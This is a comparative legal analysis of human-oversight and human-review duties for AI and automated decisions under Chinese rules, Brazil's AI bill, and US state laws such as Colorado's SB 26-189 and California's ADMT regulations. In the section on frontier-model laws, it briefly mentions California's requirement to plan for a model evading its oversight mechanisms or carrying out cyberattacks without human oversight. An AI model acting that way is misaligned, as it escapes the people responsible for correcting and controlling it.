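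The same law also requires an organisation to assess the effect on personal information before it starts making automated decisions, and to keep the records for at least three years, as Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2025) explains. Under Article 66, fines for serious breaches can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, far more than the fines in China's AI-specific rules.

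### The human takeover that China dropped

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed rules for AI companions and similar services. If a user clearly stated an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, Article 11 of the draft required a person to take over the conversation and the company to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the draft as moving well beyond the early focus on content controls, towards addiction and psychological harm.

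The final measures, which five agencies issued on 10 April 2026, do not include the takeover requirement. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) compares the two versions and lists the takeover among several rigid requirements that the agencies relaxed. The measures took effect on 15 July, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

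| | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, in force since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Human-like services with emotional interaction | Only those with continuous emotional interaction |
| User states an intention to commit suicide or self-harm | A person takes over the conversation | Company takes "necessary" measures, such as providing assistance |
| Guardian or emergency contact | Company must contact them | Company must contact them, also in cases of major financial loss |
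| Company's own safety assessment | Must cover human takeover | Must cover "intervention management" |
| Fines in the measures themselves | None | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

Under the final version, a company could probably comply with software alone. The system could detect the statement, display a crisis line's number and automatically message the user's sister. The sister would then be the only person the rule clearly involves, and she can't control the system. City-Yuwa, a Tokyo law firm, translated the whole text into Japanese, and its translation also describes the duty as intervening through necessary measures, without mentioning an employee.

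The takeover would have been demanding for companies, which would have needed staff at all hours. It might also have protected users less than it seemed to, because the draft did not require those staff to be trained in helping suicidal people, and an untrained employee could make a crisis worse. Requiring companies to transfer the user to a qualified counsellor would have addressed this problem, but neither version does so.

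The final text is stricter in other ways. It bans companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives, whereas the draft allowed emotional companionship for minors if a guardian agreed. It also sets its own fines, up to about $30,000 for breaches that harm someone's life or health, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The firm also notes that the measures add to the earlier AI rules and do not replace them.

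The agencies therefore removed the clearest oversight duty but strengthened the penalties, so neither "stricter" nor "weaker" describes the whole change well. Coders also have to check which version a source describes. On 1 April 2026, Mayer Brown (2026) correctly described the draft as requiring "mandatory human operator takeover". Nine days later, that description no longer matched the adopted rules, so a coder who relied on it would record a duty for China that never took effect.

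### Ethics reviews and AI agents

Two other documents from 2026 deal with human control more generally. The first is a set of trial measures on ethics reviews of AI research and development. Latham & Watkins dates it to 20 March, and Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the industry ministry announced it on 3 April.

Universities, companies and other organisations must submit any AI project that may pose ethical risks for review, normally by their own ethics committee. The committee has 30 days to approve the project, reject it or ask for changes. Among other things, it considers whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" the basic operation of the system. Highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with safety or health risks need a second review by outside experts, although projects that already go through certain other approvals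 may be exempt.

This resembles a design duty, because a company that ignores human control may fail the review. But human control is only one item in a broad assessment, and the measures do not specify powers such as an override or a stop button. After approval, the committee reviews the project at least once a year, or at least every six months for the riskiest projects. The measures do not require anyone to watch the system itself between those reviews.

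The second document concerns AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that three agencies issued it on 8 May 2026. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), the document divides an agent's decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make alone. It also states that users should keep "the ultimate decision-making authority" over what the agent does on its own.

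For a travel agent app, this could mean comparing flights by itself, asking before it pays, and never agreeing to share the user's medical records. Jeong, the South Korean researcher, similarly suggests deciding in advance which actions require approval.

Its wording on human control is among the strongest in the Chinese documents, but it is a policy framework that directs authorities to develop rules and standards, and it contains no penalties for companies. For sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents may operate and to introduce registration, testing and recalls. Those later rules could be binding.

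The framework also protects users, who may not be the people affected by a decision. If a bank uses an agent to process loan applications, the bank is the user and keeps the final say. The applicant would still have to rely on Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law.

### One law or the whole legal order?

China's result changes considerably depending on whether a coder looks only at the generative AI measures or also at other binding rules.

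| Question | 2023 generative AI measures alone | With the other binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Can people object to an automated decision about them? | They can only complain about the service | They can refuse a significant decision made only by software |
| Can anyone stop the system? | The provider must stop illegal content | Users can also switch off their personalised recommendations |
| Must the company assign people to oversee individual decisions? | No | No general duty |
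| How large can fines be? | The measures set none | Up to 5% of turnover for serious breaches of the data protection law |

A comparison of only the named AI laws is easy to repeat, because two coders can read the same texts in full. But it understates the requirements in countries that spread their rules across several texts. It would also leave out the EU's and South Korea's rights against fully automated decisions, which are in data protection law.

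Including all of a country's laws shows more accurately what people can demand, but the search has no clear limit. Banking, employment, medical and consumer law may all contain relevant duties. At METI's February meeting, for example, a member raised the connection between physical AI and Japan's product liability law. A coder who knows Japan well will find more such provisions than one who doesn't, so the score may partly measure the coder's knowledge. A score of 0 also becomes hard to justify, because nobody can be sure they have searched every law.

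Combining the strongest parts of separate laws can also overstate the protection any one person has. A coder could credit China with the option to turn off recommendations from its rules on recommendation algorithms, the right of refusal from its data protection law and staff training from its generative AI measures. But no loan applicant has all three, because the option to turn off recommendations applies to services like news feeds and the training is for people who label data.

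A workable compromise is to report two results for each country. The first covers only the named AI law, and the second adds a fixed list of other laws, such as the general data protection law and any binding rules written specifically for AI or algorithms. The list should be the same for every country. For the second result, the coder should count only the provisions that apply to one chosen decision, such as a refused loan. China would then get credit for Article 24 of its data protection law, but not for an editor's power to rearrange a front page.

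## What would Brazil's AI bill require, and where does it stand?

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 would require human supervision of high-risk AI systems and give people affected by them a right to human review. Both provisions have broad exceptions, and neither is in force because the bill is still before the Chamber of Deputies. For now, Brazilians can rely on Article 20 of the data protection law, which lets them request a review of an automated decision but doesn't require a person to carry it out.

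### What the Senate's text would require

The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024. In the revised text from Brazil's National Congress (2024), these are the main provisions on human oversight:

| Article | Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3(III) | Principle of effective and adequate human supervision | Depends on the degree of risk |
| 6(II) | People affected by a high-risk system may contest its decisions, recommendations or predictions and request a review | Depends on the state of the art |
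| 6(III) | People affected by a high-risk system have a right to human review of decisions | Depends on context, risk and the state of the art |
| 8 | Supervisors of a high-risk system must be able to understand, interpret, decide and intervene | Not required if impossible or disproportionate |
| 18 | Companies record how far human supervision contributed to a high-risk system's results | "Reasonable efforts" |
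| 23(II) | Public bodies guarantee human explanation and review | Decisions with relevant legal effects or a significant impact |

Article 8 resembles Article 14 of the EU AI Act and has almost the same aim of reducing risks from normal use and foreseeable misuse. But it leaves the details of the supervisors' powers to later regulations. It doesn't mention training, and it doesn't expressly include a power to stop the system, although the word "intervene" could cover that. It also doesn't specify whether the developer or the organisation using the system must arrange the supervision, so if a university's admissions software has no override, the university and the developer could each blame the other.

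Article 8 has a wide exception that lets a company go without human supervision if it is "demonstrably impossible or involves disproportionate effort", as long as the company takes effective alternative measures. These measures don't have to involve a person, so a recruitment website with two million applicants could argue that supervision would cost too much and use a second program to check the first. The EU AI Act lets companies adjust oversight to the risk, but has no general exception for disproportionate effort.

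Article 6 gives people a right to human review, but it sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require the reviewer to have authority to change the result. Companies must always take "effective and proportionate measures", but people can demand only what the state of the art allows.

Article 6 goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect, because it also lets people contest recommendations. A rejected job applicant could challenge the software's ranking even if a recruiter made the final decision. But the separate right to human review mentions only decisions, so the employer might argue that the recruiter has already provided that review.

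People dealing with public bodies would have a stronger right to human explanation and review. Article 23 would make an official responsible for both, and it does not repeat the state-of-the-art limit. It would also cover companies that run public services. A public body would have to stop using a system if it couldn't eliminate or substantially reduce the risks found in the system's impact assessment.

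### Which systems count as high-risk

Article 14 lists the high-risk uses, which include hiring and dismissal, student admissions, medical diagnosis, policing, border control and access to essential services. Credit scoring was in the original 2023 bill but isn't on the list, so a rejected borrower might have no right to human review. She could argue that a loan is an "essential" private service, and regulators could add credit scoring later under Article 15. *Brazil's AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, names credit scoring among the points the Chamber is most likely to revisit.

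A system falls outside the high-risk category if it does not influence the decision or only performs a narrow procedural task. Human involvement alone does not exempt it. One senator proposed exempting AI systems used in courts under human supervision, but the bill's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, rejected the idea. He wrote in the *Complementação de Voto* that supervision does not necessarily reduce the risk, because people may trust the system's results without questioning them.

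Some entries on the list could still allow a similar exemption. Admissions software, for example, is high-risk only if it is a "determining factor" in selecting students. A university whose staff study each application and make their own decisions could argue that its software is not high-risk.

The 2023 bill required companies to assess which category their systems belong to before launch. The Senate's version makes this assessment voluntary and offers benefits to companies that do it, such as more favourable treatment when authorities set penalties. Authorities can still reclassify a system.

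### Fines and start dates

Article 50 would let authorities fine a company for breaching any rule in the bill, including the duty to supervise. They could also issue a warning, publicize the breach, or suspend the system. South Korea's ministry, by contrast, can fine a company for poor supervision only after the company defies an order.

The bill seems to limit fines to both R$50 million per violation and 2% of revenue, so the lower limit applies, though summaries often give the maximum as one "or" the other. On that reading, a company with R$500 million in Brazilian revenue could be fined up to R$10 million. A company with R$10 billion could be fined up to R$50 million per violation, even though 2% of its revenue is R$200 million. The percentage applies to the revenue of the company's group in Brazil, whereas the EU uses worldwide turnover.

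Under the bill, public bodies would have the strictest duty to provide human review, but they could not be fined. Authorities could only use other sanctions, such as issuing a warning or suspending the system.

Most of the law, including the duty to supervise and the fines, would start to apply 730 days after publication. If Brazil published it in March 2027, companies would have until March 2029 to comply.

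### How the oversight provisions became weaker

The Senado Federal text of the original 2023 bill gave people more control over automated decisions:

| | Original bill, 2023 | Senate text, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Any AI decision with relevant legal effects or a significant impact (Article 10) | High-risk systems (Articles 6 and 23) |
| If human review isn't possible | Only proven impossibility excuses it, and the operator must still reconsider the case and repair any harm | The right depends on the state of the art, with "effective and proportionate" measures |
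| Irreversible or life-threatening decisions | Meaningful human involvement and a final human decision (Article 11) | Supervisors prioritise managing irreversible impacts (Article 8) |
| Live face recognition by the authorities | An official reviews the match before anyone acts on it (Article 15) | An official reviews the match, with no time stated (Article 13) |
| Deadline for an explanation | 15 days, extendable once | The authority decides |

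The biggest loss was Article 11. If a hospital used software to decide which patients received intensive care, Article 11 would have required a person to make the final decision in every case. Under the Senate's version, a supervisor would need to be able to intervene but would not have to approve each decision.

The 2023 bill also included a general right to "human determination", meaning a person takes part in the decision. Gomes removed it in November 2024, arguing that the rights to explanation, contestation and review already covered it for high-risk systems. That argument is only partly convincing, because review comes after a decision and may be too late for a patient who has been refused treatment. Barbieri Advogados' March 2026 comparison still lists the right to human determination in the Senate text, so a coder who relied on it would overstate the bill's strictness.

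The bill's statement of principle changed less. The original, as translated by the law firm Campos Thomaz Advogados (2023), called for "human participation" and "effective human supervision". The Senate replaced "participation" with "determination" but made the principle depend on the level of risk.

An even stricter bill from 2019 would have allowed AI only to assist human decision-making, according to Gomes. The Senate shelved that bill when it approved Bill 2338.

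Senators also removed a measure to ensure human review of automated decisions affecting workers, Brasil de Fato reported. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, attribute the removal of worker protections to requests from the National Confederation of Industry. Workers would keep the general right to review for high-risk uses, such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. But the Senate also dropped task allocation from the list of high-risk uses, so a delivery rider might not be able to demand human review of how an app assigns orders.

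Zanatta and Rielli still welcomed the final text because it kept the main rights and let regulators add high-risk uses. They work for Data Privacy Brasil, an organisation that helped draft the original proposal.

### The right to review that already applies

Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, gives people the right to request a review of decisions that affect their interests and are made solely by automated processing of their personal data. The article expressly includes decisions that define a person's credit, professional or consumer profile. Someone refused a loan can also ask what criteria the lender used, although the lender may withhold trade secrets.

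When President Michel Temer signed the law in August 2018, Article 20 required a "natural person" to carry out the review. The requirement disappeared before the law took effect:

- In December 2018, Temer issued Provisional Measure 869, which deleted the words "by a natural person".
- In 2019, Congress tried to restore human review while converting the measure into Law 13.853. Its version let the data protection authority take into account a company's size and how much data it processed.
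- In July 2019, President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph. His veto message argued that human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of startups, and would interfere with credit risk analysis. Congress later upheld the veto.

A lender can therefore argue that running an application through software again counts as a review. A second run might correct a data entry error, but it would probably repeat any mistake in the scoring model. Article 20 also covers only fully automated decisions, so it does not help borrowers whose applications a loan officer genuinely decided.

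Article 72 of the bill preserves rights under other laws, so Article 20 would still apply. If the Senate's text became law, a rejected job applicant would gain a right to human review, but a rejected borrower might still have only Article 20.

### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal. A special committee held twelve public hearings between May and September that year.

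The committee's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, then agreed with the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, that he would present his opinion on 19 May 2026 and the full Chamber would vote on 27 May. Neither happened. *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), by the Brazilian law firm TozziniFreire, blames the delay on political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar. The vote then slipped until after the October elections.

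On 21 August, the committee was still waiting for Ribeiro's opinion, so he had not yet formally proposed changes to the articles on oversight. The bill remains a proposal as of early December 2026. If the Chamber changes the text significantly, the Senate will have to vote again.

The bill also raises a constitutional problem because it gives new powers to the data protection authority, the ANPD, and only the executive can propose laws that create or expand certain administrative structures. In December 2025, the government submitted a separate bill to fix this. Deputies will have to combine the two bills or find another solution, because the human oversight requirements would have little effect without an authority that could lawfully enforce them.

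### The consumer bill and the rule for doctors

A separate consumer bill could close the gap for borrowers. On 23 June 2026, the Chamber's science, technology and innovation committee approved a text by deputy David Soares that combines three earlier bills. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), consumers could ask which criteria an automated decision used, appeal against it and request human review.

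TeleSíntese gives credit decisions and support for medical diagnoses as examples. A rejected borrower would therefore have a right to a human reviewer without having to show that credit scoring is high-risk. But the bill protects consumers, so it would probably not help someone rejected for a job or a public benefit. Committee approval does not make the bill law.

Doctors already face a stricter rule. A resolution of the Federal Council of Medicine, in force since 26 August 2026, treats AI as a support tool and leaves the final decision on diagnosis, prognosis and treatment to the doctor. It also forbids AI systems from communicating diagnoses or treatment decisions directly to patients. For example, a hospital can use software to flag a possible tumour on a scan, but a doctor must decide whether the patient has cancer.

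## What do US state laws require?

Colorado and California have the broadest state rules on automated decisions. Both give people a limited right to have a human review a decision, starting on 1 January 2027, but neither requires companies to assign people to oversee a system while it runs. The strictest requirements are in narrower laws, especially those that let only a clinician deny coverage for medical treatment.

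### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed a broad AI law, SB 24-205, in 2024 and replaced it before it applied. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law covers consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, puts no condition on this date, although the law firm Davis Polk says it depends on the attorney general finishing the detailed rules in time.

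| | SB 24-205 (2024, never applied) | SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | ADMT that "materially influences" a consequential decision |
| Areas of life | Eight, including legal services | Seven, without legal services |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination | None |
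| Risk management programme | Required of most deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Required of most deployers, at least once a year | None |
| Developer's documents | Uses, limits and risks of the system | Similar, plus instructions for human review where applicable |
| Human review after an adverse decision | If technically feasible | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| What counts as human review | Not defined | Defined by four conditions and the reviewer's authority |

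According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the main change is that notices replace duties of care and risk assessments. A company must tell people that it uses automated decision-making technology (ADMT) in a consequential decision, and a sign or link near the point of contact is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the technology's role and the person's rights.

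The 2024 law did not expressly require a company to assign overseers either. But a company that left its hiring software unsupervised would have struggled to show reasonable care, and its impact assessment had to describe how it oversaw the system. SB 26-189 removes both indirect reasons to supervise software before anyone complains.

Ordinary discrimination law still applies. If hiring software keeps rejecting older applicants, they can sue the employer, and the court divides the fault between the employer and the developer. But Colorado's AI law no longer requires the employer to look for this problem in advance.

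### What makes a human review "meaningful"

The 2024 law let people appeal, with human review if technically feasible, unless an appeal was against their interests, for example because a delay could endanger their life. It did not specify what the reviewer had to do, so a bank could have argued that an employee had carried out a human review by rereading the credit score and confirming it.

SB 26-189 closes off that argument. The reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision, and must also meet four conditions:

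- They consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, such as a borrower's payslips.
- They have training in how to conduct the review.
- They do not default to the system's output.
- They have enough information to understand what the output is for, its limits, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

This requirement describes the reviewer's work in more detail than the GDPR's right to "human intervention" or the right to human review in Brazil's bill. Like those rights, it helps only people who ask for a review.

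The legislature improved the review itself, but the new qualifier gives companies more room to refuse one. Having a person read a loan file is almost always technically feasible, so the 2024 exception would seldom have excused a lender. Under "commercially reasonable," companies can also cite cost. A lender that makes thousands of very small loans could argue that a trained reviewer would cost more than each loan earns.

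### The attorney general's draft rules

The attorney general must clarify these terms in binding rules by 1 January 2027. The attorney general's office, the Colorado Department of Law, published two non-binding drafts ahead of a public hearing on 26 October 2026. *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) came out on 11 August, and a revised draft followed on 6 October.

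Under the August draft, the reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. They need enough knowledge of the subject for what is at stake. Senior managers may not steer the reviewer, and the company must protect them from retaliation. ADMT may not assist with the review, so a company couldn't use a second program to summarise the file and suggest an answer.

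The draft would also require the company to confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. Where possible, the company would suspend the decision during the review. Its reply would have to give reasons specific to the person's evidence. The company would keep a record of who reviewed the case, what training and evidence they had, and why they decided as they did.

Under the August draft, the company has the burden of proving, with specific evidence, that a review is not commercially reasonable. Relevant factors include the harm to the person, whether the company can reverse it, the company's size and the availability of qualified reviewers. If the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable. The company can rebut this by showing that a review is technically or financially impossible or could not change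 the outcome.

In one of the draft's examples, a landlord refuses to renew a low-income tenant's lease because software predicts that she will not pay. Her file lists breaches of the rental agreement, but investigations had cleared her of some of them. The software never had this information, so checking whether it worked properly would not help, and the reviewer has to consider her new evidence. In a variation, the data are correct and show that she has always paid on time. The reviewer then suspects a fault in the software and has to examine it, or decide the case again if the company cannot fix the software.

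Another example is much less demanding. A shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card, and she asks for a review. The reviewer may stop after finding that the software worked as intended and that her credit score was below the required level. This is hard to reconcile with the Act, which requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the software's output. If the final rules keep this example, some applicants will get a check of the software but no new review of their own case.

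Businesses and consumer groups disagree about how strict the rules should be. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the October version of the human review rule was still more prescriptive than the Act. The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay jointly asked for stronger rules, and one of EPIC's lawyers testified at the hearing.

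### When a person's involvement takes a decision outside Colorado's Act

The right to review depends on whether software "materially influenced" the decision. Under SB 26-189, the software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. A tool that only summarises or organises files for a person to read doesn't count.

A person's final approval does not change this by itself. If a bank's loan officer decides after seeing a score, the score may still have materially influenced her. Because that influence is hard to prove, the October draft presumes it, according to Crenshaw, if the output concerns the person the decision is about, the decision-maker reviewed the output, and the output is consistent with the final decision. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial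 information, or that it consistently applied a fixed cut-off.

Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A careful loan officer who reaches the same answer as the software for her own reasons would trigger it, and this would happen more often as the software became more accurate. Crenshaw also argues that the presumption removes the incentive to have people review decisions.

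A company can still rebut the presumption if it reviews cases independently and keeps records, so that last point overstates the problem. Without the presumption, a rejected borrower would have to prove that the loan officer relied on the score, using records that only the bank holds. But the presumption also creates paperwork for companies whose staff already make their own judgments, and even the loan officer may not be able to tell how much a score affected her decision.

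### The people Colorado's Act leaves out

The Act's seven areas are education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. Its exemptions cover much of insurance and health care. An insurer subject to Colorado's separate law on insurers' use of data and algorithms automatically complies with SB 26-189 in its insurance business. Hospitals, health plans and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA are mostly exempt, except as employers. Out-of-state health care providers do not get this exemption.

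A patient may therefore have no right to a review under SB 26-189 if a health insurer uses software to deny coverage for her operation, even though the law's list includes both health care and insurance. She could request a review if the same insurer used software to reject her job application.

Schools and universities can rely on their existing procedures for inspecting and correcting student records, if these offer a reasonable way to ask for reconsideration. The employment category covers work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so a delivery rider working as an independent contractor might have no right to challenge how an app assigns orders.

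### Penalties and the xAI lawsuit

SB 26-189 relies on the Colorado Consumer Protection Act for its penalties. It treats a breach as a deceptive trade practice, which carries a civil penalty of up to $20,000 per violation. Each affected consumer can count as a separate violation, so an employer that wrongly refused a review to 50 rejected applicants could, in theory, have to pay $1 million.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. A rejected applicant cannot sue a company under it for refusing a human review, though she can still sue under other laws. Until 2030, if the company seems able to fix the breach, the attorney general must first notify it and can go to court only if it doesn't fix the breach within 60 days. The attorney general does not have to offer this grace period for knowing or repeated violations.

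The Act gives the attorney general's department $46,190 for its first budget year, assuming it needs 0.4 of an additional full-time employee. That is very little to supervise every bank, employer and landlord in the state that uses such software, so enforcement will probably depend on complaints. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general has also said that the office will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw complains that this promise is not binding and wants at least twelve months to prepare.

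The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to challenge the 2024 law. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that the case was continuing and that enforcement was suspended. The suspension has no practical effect before 1 January, because no company has to comply until then. It is unclear whether it would cover the new Act after that date. The legislature has repealed the 2024 law's duty of care, so xAI would probably have to explain what it still objects to. Meanwhile, the attorney general is still writing the rules and telling businesses how the office will enforce them.

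### California's test for human involvement

California regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT) through its consumer privacy law, the CCPA. The state's privacy agency has finalised the regulations, and the ADMT duties start on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), these duties cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making.

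A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must do or have three things:

- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

California's duties on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) do not apply if an employee's review meets a demanding test set out in the regulations. South Korea's guidelines on high-impact AI use a similar idea, but California's test is legally binding. The test does not set a minimum time per case, so there could be disputes about whether someone who handled 300 applications in a day really analysed them.

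The same hiring software can therefore have a different status in each state:

| How the employer makes the decision | Colorado, under the October draft rules | California |
|---|---|---|
| Software rejects applicants automatically | Covered | Covered |
| A manager approves every rejection without reading the file | Covered | Covered |
| A manager studies the ranking and the CV, then rejects someone the software ranked low | Presumed covered, unless the employer shows an independent review | Not covered |
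| A manager studies both, then rejects someone the software ranked high | No presumption | Not covered |

### Opting out or appealing in California

If the regulations apply, the business must tell people about the ADMT before using it and answer questions about how it reached a result. The business must also either let people opt out of the automated decision, in which case the business uses another process, or let them appeal to a human reviewer who has authority to overturn the decision.

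The business chooses whether to offer an opt-out or an appeal. A rejected tenant can't insist on an appeal if the landlord has given her an opt-out, and if she didn't use it in time, she may have no way to get a human to reconsider. But unlike Colorado's right to review, an opt-out works before any harm occurs.

California has a further exception for hiring and admissions. A business does not have to offer either option if it uses the software solely to assess how well someone would perform, and the software works for this purpose without unlawful discrimination. Many vendors claim that their CV-screening tools do this. When the exception applies, a rejected applicant can still ask for information about the decision but has no right to have a person reconsider it.

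The CCPA's limits narrow California's regulations further. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they cover a business only if it has annual revenue above about $28 million, processes the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's law has no size threshold and includes nonprofits. California's list of significant decisions includes lending but omits insurance and public benefits. The CCPA also exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes much of what a bank holds on a loan applicant, so many rejected borrowers may get little from the regulations.

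### Health insurance laws that reserve denials to clinicians

Some states have stricter rules for health insurers that use software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. These rules require a person to make the decision, so patients don't have to ask for a human review afterwards.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make that determination. In Texas, SB 815 of 2025 prohibits companies that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, even in part. Arizona's HB 2175, also from 2025 and in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to personally review each denial based on medical necessity, using independent medical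 judgment. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

These duties require operators to act in each individual case, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires only for remote biometric identification. They also deliberately cover only denials. An insurer may let software approve operations without human review, because a wrong denial can harm the patient much more than a wrong approval, which costs the insurer money.

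None of the three laws sets a minimum time for the doctor's review, so a doctor could still accept a recommendation to deny after a few seconds. Under Arizona's wording, this is a breach if the doctor relied only on the recommendation. In Texas, it is illegal for the insurer's reviewers to use the software even partly to make a denial. Proving either violation would require good records of how the doctor worked.

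### Laws on government use

State legislatures have also restricted how their own officials use AI. Virginia's HB 1642 of 2025, which covers AI tools in criminal justice, requires a judge or another responsible official to make decisions on matters such as bail, prosecution, sentencing and parole. A judge can therefore read a software estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend, but must still decide the sentence.

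Montana's HB 178, from the same year, applies to state and local government more widely. It requires a person in an appropriate position to review certain decisions and recommendations from an AI system. It also bans some uses, such as manipulating people's behaviour.

Both laws require a person to take part before the decision takes effect, but neither describes the reviewer's work in as much detail as Colorado's SB 26-189 does. The Virginia law requires a human decision-maker but doesn't require that person to understand the tool, so a judge who always followed the software's estimate could comply with the wording.

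### Employment laws

State laws on AI at work mostly require disclosure. Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. It does not require a human to make or review these decisions. Mills reports that Connecticut employers have had to disclose since 1 October 2026 whether layoffs involved AI. They do so in the notices that federal law requires before large layoffs.

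A worker in Connecticut may therefore learn that AI played a part in her job loss without gaining any way to have a person reconsider the decision. New York City's hiring law likewise relies on audits and notices. California came closest to a general oversight duty for employers. In 2025, its legislature passed SB 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

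### Frontier-model laws

California and New York also regulate developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Neither state's law requires a person to supervise a model, approve its actions or review its decisions.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Their published plans must cover the risk that a model used inside the company evades its oversight mechanisms. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also covers, for example, a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The definition creates no duty to provide that oversight, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard for human controls.

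New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, similarly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

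As of early December 2026, state AI laws remain in force despite the White House's opposition, and Congress has not passed a general law to override them. The most prominent attempt this year is a June draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would block some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says it targets state laws related to AI development. That would most obviously threaten the frontier-model laws. A rule on how an employer uses hiring software might survive, depending on how Congress defined "development".

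The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws also faces organised opposition. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November that EPIC has contested every federal move to override these laws since the order and maintains that no president or agency can erase them. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast this change, although the new Congress could agree on a federal standard. For now, companies in Colorado and California therefore have to prepare for 1 January.

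## How do the laws compare on one scale?

As written, the EU AI Act scores highest under both formulas, and Colorado's 2026 law comes second. But in early December 2026, South Korea's AI Basic Act is the only scored AI law with an oversight duty that companies must already follow. Adding data protection law changes the order again, mainly because it raises China's score from zero to just below the EU's.

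### One rejected applicant under seven regimes

A retailer advertises an office job. Software from a vendor ranks the 400 applications, and a recruiter approves the ranking without opening the CVs. The applicant in 212th place gets a rejection email.

| Regime | Does it cover the ranking software? | Who must oversee the software? | What can the applicant demand? | From when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
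| EU: AI Act | Yes | The vendor designs it for oversight and the retailer assigns a trained person | An explanation of the software's role | 2 December 2027 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Uncertain | The vendor, but probably not the retailer | Nothing | 22 January 2026 |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act | Yes, but without an oversight duty | Nobody | Nothing | No date |
| China: generative AI measures | No | Nobody | Nothing | No date |
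| Brazil: Bill 2338/2023 (proposed) | Yes | Unclear whether vendor or retailer | Human review, within limits | 730 days after publication, if enacted |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Yes | Nobody while it runs | Human review, if commercially reasonable | 1 January 2027 |
| California: ADMT regulations | Yes | Nobody while it runs | Information, and perhaps an opt-out or appeal | 1 January 2027 |

The EU gives the clearest answer. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists automated tools that match and rank job candidates as high-risk, and a recruiter's click does not change that classification.

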